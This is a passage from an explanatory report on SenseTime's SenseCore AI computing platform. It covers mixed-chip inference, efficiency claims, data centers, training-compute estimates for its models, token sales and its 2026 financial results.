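1. **Prefill.** The model processes the whole prompt, many tokens at a time. It stores intermediate results for each token in a "KV cache", so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This stage mainly needs fast arithmetic.
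2. **Decode.** The model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and the cache from memory. This stage mainly needs memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory.

If a model's parameters fill 140 gigabytes and the hardware reads two terabytes per second, one pass through the parameters takes 0.07 seconds. A single pass can process a 1,000-token prompt during prefill, but it produces only one token of a user's answer during decode. That user therefore gets about 14 tokens per second, however fast the chip's arithmetic is. Operators can serve many users in the same pass, but the chip then has to read each user's cache too.

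Many operators already run prefill and decode on separate machines, usually with the same type of chip. SenseTime uses domestic chips with low-cost computing power for prefill and high-end GPUs with more memory bandwidth for decode. A domestic chip reads the prompt and builds the cache. The system then sends the cache over the network to a high-end GPU, which writes the answer.

In one type of workload, domestic chips handle prefill for about 99% of requests. High-end GPUs process the extremely long prompts and serve as backup elsewhere.

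At first, moving the cache overwhelmed the network when several machines sent caches to the same destination at once. Zhou Mingjun, who manages SenseTime's token service, recalled a period when the cluster's network switches kept raising alarms. The team now reuses stored caches where it can, manages traffic more carefully and has installed faster networking. SenseTime is also testing a version in which idle domestic chips in one city do the prefill and high-end GPUs in another do the decode.

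The 99% figure covers only the first stage of one workload. High-end GPUs still generate the answers, so SenseTime still needs them. Xuan compared the domestic chips to a lever, saying they might let a given amount of high-end computing produce two or three times as many tokens. That is a large gain if it holds up, but the supply of high-end GPUs still limits how many answers the system can generate.

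### What the efficiency gains mean

SenseTime has published several similar-looking figures for its gains in MFU, the share of a chip's theoretical speed in use. Yang Fan, the head of the SenseCore business, said in July 2026 that mixed inference had raised the MFU of mainstream domestic chips by 85% to 152%. In its results for the first half of 2026, SenseTime said it had increased MFU "by up to 2.5 times" over the chipmakers' own baselines.

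These are probably the same result. A 152% increase brings a chip to 2.52 times its starting level, and an 85% increase brings it to 1.85 times. The company's phrase should therefore read "to up to 2.5 times", because an increase *by* 2.5 times would literally mean 3.5 times the baseline.

Neither version gives the MFU that the chips actually reached:

| Assumed baseline MFU | After a gain of 85% | After a gain of 152% |
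|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 25.2% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 50.4% |
| 30% | 55.5% | 75.6% |

A chip can't run faster than its theoretical maximum, so the chip with the largest gain must have started below 40% of that speed. It may have started far lower, and a low starting point makes a large percentage gain easier to achieve.

Part of the gain may also come from the choice of task. Prefill keeps a chip's arithmetic units much busier than decode does, so a chip that does only prefill will tend to have a higher MFU even without better software.

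Yang also said that, for the same cost, the mixed system produced 2.5 times as many tokens as a system that uses only one type of domestic chip. This figure measures output per yuan rather than MFU, and only the mixed system includes high-end GPUs. It supports combining domestic chips with high-end GPUs, but it doesn't show that domestic chips could do the whole job as cheaply.

Xuan expects stronger domestic chips in 2027 and plans to work with their makers on a larger scale. If those chips have enough memory bandwidth, SenseTime could also run more of the decode work on them.

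### Sunrise and the Hong Kong center

SenseTime also designed its own chips. It started work on the first, the STPU, in 2018 and had produced 11,000 of them by mid-2021. The STPU ran trained models to analyze video, so it could not replace the GPUs used to train large models. SenseTime was developing training chips as well.

SenseTime's chip business is now a separate company, Sunrise, which develops chips for inference (running finished models). TechNode's *SenseTime spinout Sunrise reportedly raises RMB2 billion at RMB20 billion valuation* (2026) says the reported deal would nearly double Sunrise's previous valuation. SenseTime stopped including its "AI GPU chip company", apparently Sunrise, in its consolidated accounts at the start of 2025, but still calls it a close partner. The valuation shows that investors expect demand for domestic inference chips, but not how many of these chips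 SenseTime uses.

SenseTime's largest announced commitment to domestic chips is in Hong Kong. On 16 June 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Hong Kong Science and Technology Parks Corporation, a public body, for a data center with domestic GPUs and a target of 40,000 petaflops by 2030. Jiang (2026) reports that the partners plan to build it in three stages and expect to finish the first by the end of 2026. The center is meant for training and inference. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so the location wouldn't give SenseTime easier access to restricted chips.

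The target of 40,000 petaflops is ambitious. It would take 80,000 chips at an assumed 500 teraflops each, 16 times as many as in the mixed cluster of 2025. The chips wouldn't all have to work on one job, but SenseTime would need a large and steady supply.

The project announcement also repeats an old confusion between the Lingang center and the whole SenseCore platform. After describing the center, SenseTime says that "its total computing power has reached 40,400P", which is the figure it gave for the platform in March 2026. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Lingang alone is already as large as the planned Hong Kong center.

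## Models trained on SenseCore and the customers who rent it

SenseTime has released many AI models since the Lingang center opened, but there is no known public record that it trained any of the major ones there. The company usually credits SenseCore as a whole. For some models, even the use of SenseCore is presumed, because SenseTime's researchers work on it.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Where SenseTime trained it |
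|---|---|---|---|
| Large vision models | 2022 | Up to 32 billion | Presumably SenseCore |
| SenseChat, part of the first SenseNova | April 2023 | Over 100 billion | SenseCore, site not named |
| InternLM, with Shanghai AI Laboratory | June 2023 | 104 billion | Unknown |
| SenseNova 5.0 | April 2024 | About 600 billion | SenseCore, site not named |
| SenseNova V6 | April 2025 | About 600 billion | SenseCore, site not named |
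| SenseNova V6.5 | July 2025 | Total not published | SenseCore, site not named |
| Kairos 3.0 | December 2025 | 4 billion | Clusters of domestic chips, site not named |
| SenseNova-U1 (smaller version) | April 2026 | Two streams of 8.2 billion | SenseCore, site not named |

The SenseNova entries are based on SenseTime's results for the first half of 2026, in which the company describes SenseCore as the system on which it trains, refines and runs its SenseNova models but doesn't discuss each version separately.

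SenseTime very likely trained some of its SenseNova models at Lingang. When SenseNova 5.0 came out in April 2024, the center had about two thirds of SenseCore's computing power, so it was the obvious place for the thousands of connected GPUs needed to train a model of that size. The argument is weaker for V6.5, because the center's share had fallen to roughly 40% by late 2025.

The evidence about where the 2022 vision models were trained is circumstantial. SenseTime first built SenseCore for its own research, including computer vision, according to 数智前线. Lingang was open in 2022, but the company also had 23 older clusters.

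InternLM is the hardest model to attribute to SenseCore. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a separate research institute, developed this language model with SenseTime and several universities. The laboratory and SenseTime were close, and SenseTime's founder Tang Xiao'ou headed both. But the laboratory has its own computing clusters, and joint authorship doesn't show whose machines trained the model. InternLM is therefore evidence of SenseTime's expertise, but it doesn't show what the company's data centers have done.

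The most specific claim is about Kairos, a "world model" that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change. SenseTime says it trained the model entirely on domestic computing clusters, but doesn't say which city they are in. It measured the finished model's speed on an Nvidia A800, so it evidently still had access to that chip.

### How much computing SenseNova-U1 needed

SenseNova-U1 is the best-documented of these models. It reads and produces both text and images, using one stream of 8.2 billion parameters for understanding and another of the same size for generating images. Each token passes through only one stream. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) lists the number of tokens in each main training stage, which is enough to roughly estimate the training compute.

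A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Two of them produce the model's prediction, and four work out how to change the parameters. For all the listed stages together:

6 × 8.2 billion parameters × 3.45 trillion tokens ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations

The Lingang center's opening design was 3,740 petaflops. At an assumed MFU of 40%, that gives about 1,500 petaflops of useful computing, enough to finish the job in some 32 hours:

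| Stage | Tokens (trillion) | Hours at 3,740 petaflops and 40% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding warm-up | 0.75 | 7 |
| Image-generation pretraining | 1.38 | 13 |
| Joint training of both streams | 1.19 | 11 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.13 | 1 |
| Total | 3.45 | 32 |

The biggest omission is the training of the model SenseTime started from, which SenseTime didn't have to do itself. U1 uses the same underlying language model as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, apparently Qwen3-8B. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so by the same formula, training the starting model took roughly ten times as much computing as the stages in the table.

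The estimate also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, which grows with the length of the text. If every training sequence were one continuous document of 32,768 tokens, the longest length used, attention would add about two thirds to the total. Real sequences often combine shorter items, which need less computation. However, the formula slightly overcounts where SenseTime froze part of the model and trained the rest.

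After the listed stages, SenseTime trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model generated images and a scoring system rewarded the better ones. The smaller U1 went through 2,200 rounds of 768 images each, or about 1.7 million in total. SenseTime then trained a faster version that needs fewer steps to make an image. It also used AI models to write captions and regenerate answers for the training data. The 32 hours exclude all of this work, as well as failed runs and experiments, which can easily use more computing than the final run.

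Even if the true total was several times higher, U1 is a small job for a center of Lingang's size. Dividing each stage's tokens by its number of steps and its sequence length, as listed in the training recipe, gives about 190 to 450 sequences per step. In the simplest arrangement, where each GPU handles one sequence at a time, that would mean a few hundred GPUs, though SenseTime could have used more by splitting sequences between GPUs. At 40% MFU, 450 A100s would complete the listed stages in about five weeks and occupy less than 4% of Lingang's opening design. SenseTime had clusters of more than 450 GPUs in 2020.

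Training InternLM, a larger model with 104 billion parameters, on 1.6 trillion tokens works out to about 10^24 operations. That would occupy the center's full capacity, as designed for its opening, for nearly eight days. The center's size therefore makes more sense for running many jobs at once, or for training much bigger models, than for training any single model here with a published token count.

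The training recipe in *SenseNova-U1* gives learning rates and step counts but not the chips or location. The paper names two Nvidia GPUs, the 5090 and the L40S, but only for running the finished model. The recipe in *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), on the next version, also lists no chips or site. The paper doesn't give token totals either, so the same estimate isn't possible. U1.5 trained for 555,500 steps from image-generation pretraining to fine-tuning, compared with 393,000 for U1.

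### From renting GPUs to selling tokens

SenseTime had outside customers for its computing power soon after Lingang opened. *AI computing resource to turn 'a public service' in Lingang* (Zhu, 2023) reports that SenseCore had served over 40 core clients by May 2023, more than 10 of them for large models. They worked in fields such as driving, drug development and academic research. This was during the rush to build large models that followed ChatGPT.

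Customers who rent GPUs pay for time, however well they use the chips, but when they buy tokens they pay for what a model reads and writes, so SenseTime bears the cost of inefficiency. If a server costs RMB 100 an hour to run and processes 10 million tokens in that hour, each million costs RMB 10. Software that doubled the number of tokens processed per hour would cut that to RMB 5, and SenseTime could keep the difference or lower its price.

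SenseCore's Xuan Shanming compared the old rental business to real estate, with operators buying equipment, renting it out and recovering the money month by month. He told 数智前线 that the same equipment can now make or lose money depending on how well the operator runs it.

Token sales have grown extremely fast in 2026:

| Period | Tokens per day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | About 0.4 trillion | 数智前线 |
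| July 2026 | 2.4 trillion | SenseTime |
| October 2026 | 6 trillion | Eastmoney |
| End of 2026 | 10 trillion (forecast) | 数智前线 |

These are all company figures for the whole SenseCore platform. The October number comes from a business update reported in Eastmoney's *商汤日均Token服务量增至6万亿，第三季度生成式AI收入同比增长超一倍* (2026), which adds that SenseTime built an inference cluster of about 10,000 mixed chips in the third quarter.

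July's token volume was about 22 times that of a year earlier, while SenseCore's petaflops only about doubled between August 2025 and August 2026. Better software can explain part of the gap, and SenseTime probably also moved capacity from other work to serving models. The mix of tokens also matters, though SenseTime doesn't break down the total. A token from a small model takes far less computing than one from a large model, and a token reused from a stored cache takes less still.

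Six trillion tokens a day is about 69 million a second. If processing each token involved 30 billion parameters and two operations per parameter, the useful computing would be about 4,200 petaflops, or 9% of SenseCore's rated total. The real figure depends heavily on which models customers use, but the volume is plausible for a platform of this size.

Much of the demand comes from other AI developers. In what SenseTime calls "wholesale," it runs models for the companies that made them, and those companies deal with the final users. Their demand is large and steady enough to keep over a thousand machines busy, according to 数智前线. SenseTime began supplying leading developers at scale in April or May 2026, and by August it was serving four outside developers.

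Yicai's *商汤大装置为智谱GLM-5.3-Flash提供国产算力与Token服务* (2026) reports that SenseTime provides domestic computing power and token services for Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash. Zhipu also competes with SenseNova, so SenseTime can now earn money from a rival's success. But a wholesaler with only a few big customers risks losing a lot of volume if one of them moves to another cloud or builds its own.

SenseTime's other customer counts are for different lines of business. The "over 1,000 enterprise customers" in its 2026 results bought AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as preparing a report. These customers use SenseCore indirectly through the agents and didn't rent it.

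### The "nearly 50%" market share

SenseTime holds nearly half of China's "neocloud" market, according to a report by the research firm Frost & Sullivan on the first half of 2026. A neocloud is a cloud company built around AI from the beginning. Frost & Sullivan puts general cloud providers, which added AI to an existing business, in a separate category, so SenseTime's share excludes the largest companies a customer might choose instead.

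If specialists made up a tenth of all AI cloud sales in China, SenseTime's share of the whole market would be just under 5%. The coverage of the Frost & Sullivan report doesn't give the specialists' actual share, so SenseTime's overall share could be higher or lower.

The same firm's report for the first half of 2025 did rank the whole market. According to SenseTime, it placed SenseCore "among the top 4" and first among AI-native clouds. A company would normally advertise third place as third, so SenseCore was probably fourth. The fourth-largest company in a market can have at most 25% of it, and usually has much less.

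SenseTime leads this category but is not large by international standards. The American neocloud CoreWeave had revenue of $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026. SenseTime's entire generative AI business, including its applications, had revenue of RMB 2.33 billion, or roughly $350 million, in six months.

### Lingang and the other sites

SenseCore's newer sites, such as the one in Yancheng, are mostly joint projects with local governments and telecom operators. The first phase of the Yancheng center has 3,000 petaflops, according to 宋. That is close to what SenseTime designed Lingang for in 2022, but about 6% of SenseCore's total in August 2026.

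In November SenseTime agreed to build a "token factory" in Yancheng with the local high-tech zone and the Jiangsu branch of China Mobile. The city has offshore wind and solar power, and SenseTime plans to schedule computing jobs and battery charging around the weather, electricity prices and each job's deadline. It also wants to sell local manufacturers AI models that find defects in solar panels and help maintain wind turbines.

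SenseTime has also deployed a cluster of domestic chips in Saudi Arabia. It doesn't publish a capacity figure for each site.

SenseTime owns Lingang, so it can change anything at the site, from the battery to the scheduling software, without a partner's approval. Lingang is still the largest SenseTime site with a published capacity, which makes it the natural place for large training runs.

Selling tokens doesn't require one large site, so that part of the business is better suited to places with cheap power, like Yancheng. SenseTime hasn't said how many of its six trillion daily tokens come from Lingang.

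### The 2026 accounts

The accounts show how quickly the cost of running data centers is rising, but not whether Lingang, or even SenseCore as a whole, makes money, because SenseTime reports computing, models and applications together as generative AI.

| RMB million | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 2,358 | 2,911 |
| Generative AI revenue | 1,816 | 2,327 |
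| Depreciation and amortization in cost of sales | 88 | 297 |
| AI data center operating costs | 80 | 233 |
| Gross profit | 908 | 1,206 |
| Research and development | 2,119 | 1,756 |
| Other gains, net | 641 | 2,127 |
| Net profit or loss | −1,489 | 617 |

SenseTime's cost of sales included RMB 362 million more in data center operating costs and depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over the years it is used, than a year earlier. That increase equaled about 70% of the RMB 512 million growth in generative AI revenue. Gross profit still rose because spending on hardware and subcontractors fell.

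Some of that depreciation may have moved from one expense line to another. Company-wide depreciation and amortization rose by only RMB 95 million, less than half the increase in cost of sales. One likely reason is that customers now use servers that SenseTime's researchers used before. That would fit the growth in token sales, although lower office costs also explain part of the difference.

SenseTime's first net profit depended on its investments. The company reported RMB 2.13 billion in other gains, including RMB 1.25 billion in unrealized gains, mainly from the rising value of AI companies it holds shares in, and RMB 521 million from disposing of subsidiaries. Without other gains, its operating profit of RMB 945 million would have been a loss of about RMB 1.18 billion. The Standard's *China's SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* (2026) attributes the profit partly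 to a rally in AI-related asset prices, and SenseTime acknowledges that the gains contributed.

The company's adjusted loss of RMB 386 million is a better guide, but it still understates the loss because it excludes the unrealized gains but includes the RMB 521 million from disposals. Without the disposals, the loss would be about RMB 907 million. SenseTime also reports positive adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) of RMB 385 million, which would be negative without the disposals. EBITDA also excludes depreciation, an important cost for a company whose main equipment is chips that soon become outdated.

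Gross margin rose from 38.5% to 41.4%, and recurring revenue more than doubled to RMB 1.14 billion. Research spending alone still exceeded gross profit.

Generative AI revenue more than doubled year over year in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney, after rising 28% in the first half. The jump coincided with the surge in token sales, but the report includes no profit figure, so SenseTime's profit per token is unclear.
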